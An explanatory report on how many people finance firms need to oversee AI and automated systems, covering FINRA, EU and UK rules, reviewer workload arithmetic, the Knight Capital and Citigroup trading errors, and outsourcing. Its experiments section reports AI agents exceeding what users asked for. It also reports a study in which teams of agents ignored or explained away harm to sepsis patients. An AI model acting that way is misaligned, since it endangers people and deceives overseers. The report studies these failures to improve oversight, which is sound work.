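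A principal must also approve each customer's account for options trading. Robinhood, an online broker, used what it called "option account approval bots" for this, with only limited oversight by principals. FINRA found that the bots often approved customers whose information was inconsistent or illogical, and in 2021 it fined the firm $57m for this and several other failures. A broker that uses software to assess options customers needs principals who examine the software's decisions and can reject them, though the case does not show that such software is prohibited.

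No comparable rule requires a person to approve each piece of investment advice. A robo-adviser in the US must act in its client's best interest. An EU firm must check that its advice is suitable for the client, and automating the advice does not reduce the firm's responsibility for that check. An automated adviser therefore needs people mainly to test and correct the system.

Every FINRA broker must also name at least one principal as its chief compliance officer. FINRA's *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes* requires the chief executive to certify each year that the broker has processes for maintaining, testing and updating its compliance policies. This is separate from the certification under the market access rule, so the chief executive of a broker with direct access to an exchange must sign both. Before signing either, a sensible chief executive will want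 someone to have checked that it is accurate.

### FINRA's guidance on AI agents

FINRA first covered AI agents in its annual oversight report for 2026. The report's section on generative AI, *GenAI*, lists agents that act "without human validation and approval" as a risk. It suggests that brokers consider where to have a human in the loop, how to track agents' actions and how to restrict what they can do. It does not require a person to approve any particular action.

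Some lawyers read the report more strongly. DLA Piper (2025) concluded that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or modified quality control when a broker uses generative AI. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argued that a broker's obligations change materially once its AI can act as well as generate text. But this change comes from the existing rules, because a principal has a transaction to review only if the agent sends an order rather than just drafting it.

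In FINRA's January 2026 note on the types of agent that brokers are exploring, Ruppert states that the note creates no new requirements or interpretations. He also points out that agents lack human employees' tacit knowledge and may be less transparent and predictable than traditional supervision assumes. This is a good reason to examine agents more closely, but the note leaves brokers to decide how.

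FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. Its suggested safeguards include keeping detailed activity logs, establishing clear authority to shut an AI agent down, and blocking agents from systems that trade, make payments or modify accounts (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

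A broker that followed the suggestion about access could not use AI agents to place its trades. It could still send millions of orders through a conventional algorithm, which the market access rule allows. The distinction is reasonable if the conventional algorithm follows fixed rules that the broker can test thoroughly in advance, while an agent may do something nobody tested. It makes less sense for an agent that can only propose orders within tight limits that separate software enforces.

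FINRA's suggested safeguards are not rules, so a broker may give an AI agent access to its trading system. But Rule 3110 requires a "reasonably designed" supervisory system, and an examiner can ask why the broker rejected a published safeguard. The broker can answer by pointing to good test results and a person who can stop the agent, but it will probably struggle to justify its decision if it gave the agent access to save on salaries.

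The binding rules have changed little. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology. *FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages* (Shaw, 2026) reports that FINRA has sought to let brokers inspect their offices remotely on a permanent basis, after almost two years of a pilot programme. That would save inspectors' travel time, but brokers would still have to do the inspections.

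### Loan decisions and customer support

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

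Under Article 22, an automated lender can therefore either have a person genuinely decide each application, or automate the decision under an exception and have a person review it on request. Most automated lenders will prefer the second option, since few refused applicants ask for a review.

A firm will find it harder to satisfy article 22 with a clerk who simply confirms what the software recommends. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws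 strongly" on it.

The judgment creates a particular problem for credit agencies, which usually have no contract with the borrower and so cannot easily use the contract exception. It also affects lenders' staffing, because a lender that wants its underwriters to count as the decision-makers must give them information beyond the score and enough time to disagree with it. If underwriters accept the score in 99.9% of cases, the lender will have trouble showing that they make the decisions.

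Since 20 November 2026, a further EU rule, under the Consumer Credit Directive, has applied to most consumer loans of up to €100,000, apart from mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing to assess an applicant, the applicant can ask a person for an explanation, express a view and request a review of the decision. This right applies even if an underwriter made the final decision.

The UK loosened its version of article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, lenders have needed one of the three exceptions to make a solely automated decision only when it relies on especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention, so a UK lender still needs someone to handle the reviews.

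These rights belong to individuals, usually including sole traders. A lender that serves only companies does not have to offer them, so it may need fewer people to comply with these rules than a consumer lender with the same number of applications.

The EU's AI Act also requires people to supervise high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, apart from those that detect fraud. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the system's design must let them understand its limits, override its results and stop it. The Act does not require them to approve every decision. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027. ESMA notes that AI-based trading is not currently on the high-risk list, which the EU reviews every year.

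American borrowers have no general federal right to a human review. A lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific reasons or explain how to obtain them, but software can do both. Banks also follow guidance on model risk, the danger that a faulty or misused model leads to bad decisions. In April 2026, the federal banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter version, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30bn of assets. Under the new version, banks should have people who can challenge a model objectively, but the guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. It does cover a conventional credit-scoring model, even if an AI agent gathers documents for it.

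Some rules on human support apply beyond credit decisions. Since June 2026, EU consumers who deal with a financial firm's chatbot or similar tool have been able to ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The UK has no equivalent rule. Its Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules on how firms treat retail customers, requires support that meets customers' needs, including those of vulnerable customers, but does not specify that a human must provide it.

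The Duty sets no minimum number of support staff, so a UK firm could try to provide all its support through software. Mills found the Duty fundamentally sound for AI because it focuses on outcomes, and he expects consumers to need ways to understand and challenge automated decisions. A chatbot might explain a loan refusal well, but if it cannot handle a bereaved customer's report that the account holder has died, the firm has to help in some other way, which today nearly always means through a person. Better software can reduce the number of staff a firm needs for such cases.

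### Reports of suspicious activity

Money laundering rules are stricter about who decides. In the UK, the money laundering reporting officer must be an individual and must consider each staff report alongside the information the firm holds. An officer who finds grounds for suspicion but fails to tell the National Crime Agency can go to prison for up to five years.

This is an approval duty, but it applies only to cases that reach the officer. Software can monitor millions of payments, close the alerts it classifies as harmless and prepare the evidence for the rest. If it refers 20 cases a day and each takes the officer 15 minutes, the decisions take five hours. The firm can reduce that time by setting the software to refer fewer cases, but somebody should regularly check the alerts it closes.

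American law puts the duty to report on the bank or broker itself. The reporting rules do not require its anti-money-laundering officer, or any other person, to decide on each report. In practice, firms have investigators decide, because examiners want to see how the firm reached its decision. Having an analyst approve each filing, as in Mills's money-laundering example, is therefore close to a legal requirement in the UK but mostly a custom in the US.

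From 10 July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will allow firms to use AI in customer checks, but will require "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept or refuse a customer. The wording does not settle whether a person must review every application, and few other rules could make as much difference to the number of staff a European online bank needs. If someone must spend three minutes on each application, a bank that receives 2,000 a day would need about 14 people. If people only have to set the criteria, review doubtful cases and correct mistakes, two or three might be enough.

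### A refused loan and an automated trade

Suppose a nurse in Hamburg applies to an automated lender for €10,000, and the lender's AI agent detects a fall in income from her bank statements and refuses the loan. Nobody has to approve the refusal, provided the lender can rely on one of the exceptions in article 22. By custom, many lenders would still have an underwriter review a borderline case like hers first.

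The lender must tell her that it made the decision automatically and explain the main reasons. Software can do both. If she asks for a person, the lender must provide one. The reviewer sees that her income fell because she was on parental leave and that she has since returned to work, so he approves the loan. He must have the power to do this, because she is entitled to a review, and just reading out the agent's reasons would not be one.

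From December 2027, the AI Act will also require the lender to have a trained person oversee the agent, though a sensible lender would do so already. That person might notice that the agent treats parental leave as a loss of income and fix the problem for other applicants, including those who never complain.

If the nurse lived in Leeds, she could still ask for a human review under UK data law. In Ohio, she would receive the reasons for the refusal but have no general right to a human review. An American lender might employ people to hear appeals because they win back some good customers, but it could replace them with software that did this equally well.

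If an AI agent at a London trading firm decides to sell 20,000 shares, nobody has to review or approve the order before it goes out. But a designated person must have authorised the agent before it started trading, and the trader in charge and the independent risk monitor must both watch its trading in real time.

If the agent mistakenly tries to sell 20 million shares, the firm's automatic limits, which the agent cannot override, should block the order. If the agent still reports that the order is correct, the risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it before the firm may send it. Many firms also ask a trader to confirm large orders within the limits, but this is a custom that a firm can drop if its limits are tight enough.

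At an American broker with direct access to the exchange, automatic controls must also block the mistaken order, and surveillance staff must receive reports of the trades that go through. A principal reviews the broker's trading according to risk and may never see the sale of 20,000 shares. FINRA would prefer that the agent had no access to the trading system, but no rule forbids that access.

The European lender can run its agent overnight with nobody on duty, because a customer's request for a review can wait until morning, but the London trading firm must stop its agent when the people monitoring it go home.

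## How much automated work one person can oversee

Many rules require a person to watch an algorithm or review a refusal, but few limit how much work a firm may give that person, so a firm with very few staff can formally comply. Oversight is effective if the person assigned to a system is likely to notice a serious mistake and stop it, and nominal otherwise. To be effective, that person needs information about what the system is doing, time to consider it, the skill to recognise a mistake and the power to intervene.

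Suppose a lender assigns one compliance officer to approve 2,000 loan refusals a day. If the officer spends six hours a day on them, each refusal gets about 11 seconds. Even an excellent underwriter with the power to reverse any refusal can't read a bank statement in that time. At 60 refusals a day, the officer would have six minutes for each, which may be enough if the screen shows more than a credit score.

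Reviewing individual cases is different from overseeing the system that decides them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of software that evaluates job applicants. A real-time reviewer can ignore the software's evaluation and assess one applicant independently, while the people who oversee the whole system can switch the evaluation off. A firm needs more case reviewers as its volume grows, but one person can switch off a system however many decisions it makes.

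### The reviewer workload formula

A firm can estimate how many case reviewers it needs with simple arithmetic:

Reviewers needed = decisions per day × share escalated × minutes per review ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per day

If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and escalates 1% of them to a person, and each review takes six minutes, the reviews take 6,000 minutes a day. A reviewer who has six hours a day after breaks, meetings and training can work 360 of those minutes, so the firm needs 17 reviewers. If the system escalates only 0.1%, the firm needs two.

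The table shows the number of reviewers for 100,000 decisions a day, with six productive hours each.

| Share escalated | 3 minutes per review | 6 minutes per review | 30 minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42 | 84 | 417 |
| 1% | 9 | 17 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Thirty minutes per application is a realistic review time for small-business loans. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese lender whose loan officers meet each applicant online for about half an hour before they accept or change an AI model's recommendation.

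These figures are for people on duty, and a firm must employ more than that. If each reviewer works 220 days a year, a firm that needs 17 on duty must employ 20 to operate 250 days a year, or 29 to operate every day. It needs even more if cases arrive in bursts and cannot wait.

Managers will mostly try to reduce the escalation rate, because a firm that wants to grow will not reduce the number of decisions, and reviewers who hurry notice less. Changing a threshold in the software can cut the escalation rate tenfold overnight.

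A lower escalation rate can let many more mistakes through. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 decisions are wrong. At a rate of 1%, the system escalates 1,000 cases, including 300 of the mistakes. At 0.1%, it escalates 100 cases, including 60 mistakes. The firm needs 15 fewer reviewers at the lower rate, but another 240 mistakes a day reach customers. If a reviewer costs £230 a day, the firm saves £3,450, or about £14 per extra mistake. That is far less than the damage if a typical mistake does £100 of harm. The calculation assumes that reviewers correct every mistake they see. If they correct only 60%, the saving rises to about £24 per extra mistake.

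Systems often escalate the cases in which the model's confidence is low, so a mistake made with high confidence may never reach a reviewer. The firm can look for such mistakes by having people check a random sample of the decisions that the system did not escalate. Checking 100 a day would take ten hours, so a firm with a 0.1% escalation rate would need four reviewers instead of two. If 440 mistakes remained among the other 99,900 decisions each day, the sample would find about nine a month. The firm could then detect a doubling of the error rate within a month or so, but not within a day.

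Escalation can also harm the people whose cases go to a reviewer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender whose model flags uncertain predictions. If a reviewer refuses a loan that the model would have approved, escalation has left the applicant worse off. If reviewers do this more often to one group, escalation adds discrimination. A lender should therefore track what its reviewers decide in escalated cases as well as how many they complete.

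### Why people find monitoring hard

The formula treats every hour of a reviewer's attention as equally good. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they cannot automate, which are often the hardest. The operator has to monitor a process that rarely goes wrong, and people struggle to pay close attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. When the process does go wrong, the operator must take over with skills that have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

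Her argument applies well to lending. Underwriters learn to recognise a strange application by reading hundreds of ordinary ones. A lender that automates the ordinary ones and keeps five experienced people for the exceptions can manage for some years, but it is not training anyone to replace them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight they require. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe and letting the organisation blame the person who was supposed to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

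A financial firm could test at little expense how well its reviewers catch errors by hiding 50 decisions it knows to be wrong among a month's escalated cases and counting how many the reviewers correct. If they correct 20, the firm learns that they caught 40% of the planted errors, which it could not have learned from a staffing ratio.

### Experiments on human review

Recent experiments mostly support Bainbridge and Green, although people do improve on an algorithm in some conditions.

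Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action still approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. Another group could set rules in advance to allow a type of action, forbid it or have the agent ask. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for, so it blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the first group. The participants were not software professionals, and trained staff might do better, but a reviewer at a bank would also have many more than 18 actions to check in a day.

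Frequent requests for approval weaken oversight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may result less from trust in the agent than from fatigue and pressure to deliver. A 99% approval rate among a firm's staff is therefore not proof that an agent is reliable.

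Professionals in lending can also follow bad advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a loan or a job 12 times, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had. Participants were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

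An assistant that is usually right can also make its user less attentive. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 CVs each. Those with a better AI assessed the CVs less accurately than those with a worse one, apparently because they put in less effort.

Studies often find that people with an algorithm's advice do better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone. The review *Man and machine* (2026) reports this from a 2019 experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen asked people to make predictions about criminal defendants. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found much the same in debt cases, where reviewers checked whether creditors had met seven legal requirements. People alone were right 78% of the time about whether a debt was recent enough to enforce, compared with 87% for people using the AI tool and 88%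 for the tool alone. The tool alone was slightly more accurate than people using it on six of the seven requirements.

Keeping human reviewers can be more profitable than removing them. A Chinese lender studied by Chen and colleagues decided every loan by AI from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back after regulators capped its interest rates and competition pushed it towards less familiar borrowers. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the lender would have earned on the AI's terms, and found that the officers increased it on average. The officers added more when they used information that the model lacked, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments, and less at the busiest hours and around national holidays, when they were probably tired.

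In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but background information about the patient did. A reviewer who sees only what the model saw has little to add. This is a good reason to spend 30 minutes with an applicant instead of three minutes on the file, even though it takes ten times as much staff time per case.

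Reviewers also do better when they choose their disagreements carefully. In a field experiment on loan evaluation, which Tian Lu of Arizona State University described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), some evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. They did not disagree much more often than the others, but their disagreements improved more decisions because they could tell when the factors contradicted each other. Evaluators who disagreed too often made results worse. But explanations do not help with every kind of mistake. In an experiment with consumers, the FCA's *Credit where credit is due* found that their effect depended on whether the mistake was in the data or in the algorithm's logic.

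Some reviewers do more to get customers to follow advice than to correct it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied investment advice at a large European savings bank. Giving a human banker the final say over the AI's advice did not lower its quality, and customers followed it more. A bank might keep those bankers for commercial reasons, but it would need further evidence to count them as a safeguard against bad advice.

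*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to make review more effective. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree with it. Managers can limit workloads and check a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed for rubber-stamping. Most of these measures take time. If they added two minutes to a six-minute review, the firm with 17 reviewers would need 23.

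### Knight Capital in 2012

The failure of Knight Capital's trading software shows how little people can do once a fast system goes wrong. The firm handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), in late July 2012 it was updating the software that split up customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers that ran the software.

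That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that stopped the function once an order was complete, and did not retest the function. The new software reused the setting that had once activated the old function.

On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing an error message that named the old function. Nobody acted on them, as Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Trading opened at 9.30, and the faulty server began to process 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders to the market long after it had filled the originals. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares. It ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5bn in some shares and short positions of about $3.15bn in others. Knight first estimated its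 loss at $440m, but the SEC put the final figure at over $460m.

Senior staff monitoring the firm's positions saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. Their screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and the display lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

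More people watching the screen would probably have made little difference, but one more technician might have prevented the failure, since a simple check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. Better-prepared staff could also have limited the loss. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and disconnecting this one after five minutes would have saved roughly $400m at the average rate of loss.

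An automatic limit would have worked even faster. The account had a $2m limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5m a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the orders within seconds. Few people could have read the screen in that time, let alone decided what to do.

### Citigroup's basket error in 2022

Citigroup's London broker had more automatic limits than Knight and two teams to monitor trading. On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, one of its traders wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58m. According to the PRA, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order to sell $444bn of shares.

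The trader checked the total, but the price feed used to calculate it was down. The software used a price of minus one instead and displayed minus 58 million, close enough to the number the trader expected. A window then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode most of them with one click. Limits that traders could not override stopped $248bn of the order. Another window showed that about $196bn remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

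An algorithm started selling the shares at 8.56am. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. As European share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. A separate risk team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem at 9.31, 20 minutes after the trader had discovered the mistake and cancelled the order. It followed up four hours later.

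Citigroup sold $1.4bn of shares by mistake and lost $48m. In 2024, the PRA fined the broker £33.9m and the FCA fined it £27.8m.

A full team on the usual desk might have reacted sooner because it knew these orders better. But the firm already had people in two places who were responsible for noticing problems, and adding a third group would have made little sense as a response to 284 ignored alerts. Better training for the staff who covered the desk could have helped, and so could a better-designed warning. A trader who can dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click will probably read very few of them.

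The most effective remedy was again an automatic limit. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had blocked baskets above a fixed total value, which was $4bn by 2022. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order, and the firm introduced one there 11 days after the error. Even without it, automatic controls blocked or suspended about $418bn of the $444bn order, while the monitoring teams stopped nothing.

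Automatic limits still need people to maintain them. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. The PRA had also warned the firm about its trading controls several times since 2018. One engineer with the authority to correct the limits would probably have helped more than several extra people watching alerts.

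### AI systems that check other AI systems

Human reviewers are slow and miss things when tired, so a firm could have AI check the work instead. Some evidence suggests that AI would catch nearly as much. In one group in Yan's experiment, a model reviewed each of the agent's actions and blocked about 54% of the overreach. People who approved every action themselves blocked about 60%, but a gap that small could easily be chance in a study of 113 people. An AI reviewer can also work at the same pace at any hour, no matter how many cases it has already reviewed.

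An AI checker's greatest advantage is that it can check every decision. In the example with 500 mistakes among 100,000 decisions, the 17 human reviewers saw 300 of the mistakes and would fix 180 if they corrected 60% of those. An AI checker that examined all 100,000 decisions and found only half the mistakes would catch 250. It would take about 1,700 people to check every decision at six minutes each.

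The checker may not reduce staff as much as this suggests, because it will also flag good decisions. If it wrongly flags 1% of them and the firm sends every flagged case to a person, reviewers will receive about 1,245 cases a day, and the firm will need 21 people instead of 17. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, the firm will need six. The firm could let the checker block decisions without any reviewers, but at the 1% rate it would block nearly a thousand good decisions every day.

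Errors that both systems share are a more serious problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues looked for shared errors across several hundred language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. A second model can therefore catch many of the first one's mistakes and still miss a whole category of them. Having people independently check a small daily sample is a fairly cheap way to look for these shared errors, provided those people have relevant knowledge that the models lack.

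Teams of agents can also neglect problems that a single agent would fix. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model, usually testing each arrangement about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was only about one point with a less capable model, Sonnet 4.6, and just three points when Mythos Preview worked on a different task, recommending news articles.

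The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they found it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the harm or explain it away. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

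These results are a good reason not to rely on a group of reviewing agents with no one in charge. They are weaker evidence that the one in charge must be human, since the successful safety lead was an AI agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models and used the same model for every agent in a team, so they could not show whether mixing models would help. Their agents also had to choose between safety and cost, which is harder than checking finished loans against a fixed standard.

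People still have to set the standard, because an AI checker can only apply it. A lender, for example, must decide how many good applicants it will refuse to avoid one bad loan. That decision takes about as much human time for 100,000 loans a day as for 1,000. So a firm with a good AI checker can grow without hiring reviewers in proportion, as long as it keeps a few people to set the standards, maintain the automatic limits and test whether the checker works.

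## Using other companies' staff to meet the requirements

A firm with a handful of employees can pay other companies to do most of the human work it still needs. One accountant at a fund administrator can keep the books of several small funds, so their managers don't each have to hire one. Regulators readily allow this, but they rarely let the firm transfer responsibility for the work.

In the UK, a firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for it. The firm must keep enough expertise to supervise the supplier, be able to end the contract without harming its clients, and make sure the regulator can see the supplier's records and visit its premises. Senior managers cannot pass their own responsibility to the supplier, as the TSB case showed. EU law sets similar conditions for investment firms. A firm that outsources a job therefore still needs someone of its own to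 check the supplier's work, though this is a smaller job than the one it outsourced.

A licensed firm can use staff from an administrator or a compliance consultancy. A business without the licence it needs can operate under another company's licence and rely on the staff that company must have to hold it.

| Arrangement | What the small firm hands over | What it cannot hand over | Whom regulators can sanction |
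|---|---|---|---|
| Fund administrator | Bookkeeping and the calculation of the fund's value | Responsibility for a proper valuation | The manager, and sometimes the administrator |
| Outside compliance officer | Monitoring, policies and filings | The duty to comply | The firm and the officer |
| Host fund manager | The fund's licence, risk management and oversight | Its own conduct in choosing investments | The host and the investment manager |
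| Appointed representative's principal | Authorisation and supervision | The duty to stay within the activities the principal has accepted | Mainly the principal |
| Partner bank | Holding deposits | Honest marketing and its own promises to customers | The bank and, for some breaches, the app |

Regulators can also penalize outside administrators and compliance officers themselves. In 2016, the SEC charged Apex Fund Services, an administrator, with missing or ignoring signs of fraud by two managers whose funds it served, and Apex paid to settle. In 2017, the SEC suspended David Osunkwo, a consultant who acted as chief compliance officer for two affiliated advisers, for 12 months, and he paid a $30,000 penalty. He had relied on an executive's estimates and filed a report that overstated the advisers' assets by about $119m. In the UK, a firm may outsource compliance monitoring, but most investment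 firms still need an approved individual who is responsible for it.

A host fund manager holds the licence for a fund and delegates the choice of investments to a smaller company. Link Fund Solutions did this for the Woodford Equity Income Fund, which stopped withdrawals in June 2019 because it could not sell its holdings fast enough to repay investors. Link agreed to a redress scheme of up to £230m, and the FCA censured it publicly instead of fining it. Although Link was the host, the FCA also decided in 2025 to fine Neil Woodford, who ran the portfolio, £5.9m and his company £40m. Both challenged the decision.

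An appointed representative in the UK needs no authorisation of its own, because an authorised firm, its principal, accepts written responsibility for its regulated business. A start-up whose software recommends investments could work this way with very few staff. The exemption does not cover portfolio management, so some start-ups second their portfolio managers to the principal, which then formally manages the money. Since December 2022, the FCA has required principals to review their representatives every year and to have enough staff to oversee them, so the principal has to do much of the supervision that the start-up avoids.

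### Substance and the letterbox test

A licensed firm has substance if it has enough people, skill and decision-making of its own to be more than a shell. EU fund law calls a manager without substance a "letterbox entity" and does not accept it as the manager of its fund. Under the rules for hedge funds, private equity funds and similar funds, a manager becomes a letterbox entity if any of the following is true:

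- It no longer has the expertise and resources to supervise its delegates and manage the risks of delegation.
- It can no longer take senior management's decisions, especially on investment policy and strategy.
- It has lost its contractual rights to inspect, question or instruct its delegates, or cannot use them in practice.
- It delegates investment management, which includes both portfolio and risk management, to an extent that exceeds its own share "by a substantial margin".

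The law sets no percentage for the "substantial margin". Regulators look at the share of assets under delegation, but also at the strategy, the types of assets and which tasks the manager has kept.

Suppose two people in Amsterdam run a firm that manages a €300m hedge fund. They delegate all portfolio management to a New York firm, whose AI system picks the trades. The New York firm must have a licence or registration for asset management, so a software company without one could not take its place.

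The two should keep risk management to stay licensed, because if they delegated that as well, they would have no investment management left. One of them sets limits on borrowing and losses, measures the fund's risks using data that does not come from New York, and can order the delegate to reduce a position. The other decides the fund's strategy and checks the delegate's trades against it. They can outsource the bookkeeping, the technology and much of the compliance monitoring, as long as they can judge the quality of the suppliers' work.

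The manager must also be able to end the delegation immediately if investors' interests require it. If the fund owns shares in 30 large companies, the manager could sell them through a broker the next morning. If it has 3,000 derivatives positions that only the delegate's New York system can price, the right to end the contract may be useless, and the manager would probably fail to meet this requirement unless it had a replacement ready.

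Managers may be shorter of staff time than of legal powers. For example, if risk management takes 25 hours a week, oversight of the delegate 15, checks on valuation and other suppliers 10, and regulatory work and investors 20, the total is 70 hours. Two full-time staff, by the Dutch regulator's definition, work 72. Overseeing a second delegate for another 15 hours a week would require a third person. Such shortages will be easier for regulators to spot from April 2027, when EU managers must report how many full-time equivalents they employ on portfolio and risk management and how many on monitoring delegates.

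If the two people ran the same AI system themselves, the regulator would have no portfolio delegate's work to compare with theirs. It would instead ask whether they understood the system and could control it. A manager may therefore find it easier to demonstrate substance by running a model in its own office than by delegating to ten experienced portfolio managers in New York. This is slightly odd, but it follows from a test based on who makes the decisions rather than how many people are involved.

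### Partner banks and the collapse of Synapse

Many American companies that offer finance apps have no banking licence. The company finds customers and designs the service, while a partner bank holds the customers' deposits, often in one pooled account. The bank remains responsible for its controls against money laundering even if the app company's staff check customers' identities.

Some apps connected to banks through a third company. Synapse, a start-up, kept the ledger of how much money each customer of apps such as Yotta and Juno had, and sent payment instructions to several banks, including Evolve Bank & Trust. The banks could see the total in their pooled accounts but relied on Synapse's ledger to know whose money it was.

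In late 2023, Synapse moved many customers from accounts at Evolve to a programme run by its own brokerage subsidiary, which spread their cash across several banks. Synapse and Evolve were already arguing about missing money. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and a plan to sell its business for $9.7m collapsed in May. Evolve then lost access to Synapse's system and froze payments because it could no longer check customers' balances. More than 100,000 people could not reach their money, which totalled about $265m.

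The bankruptcy court put Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, in charge of Synapse. By then the company had run out of cash and was dismissing its remaining employees, so she had no money to pay the people who understood its complicated records. In June she reported that the banks held about $180m, which was $85m less than customers were owed according to Synapse's ledger. She later estimated the shortfall at $65m to $96m. The banks disagreed about where the missing money had gone.

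Deposit insurance did not cover the loss, because it pays out when a bank fails and none of the banks had failed. The banks gradually returned the money they could match to customers, but some people received very little. In November 2024, Yotta's chief executive said that 13,725 of its customers were being offered $11.8m for deposits of $64.9m.

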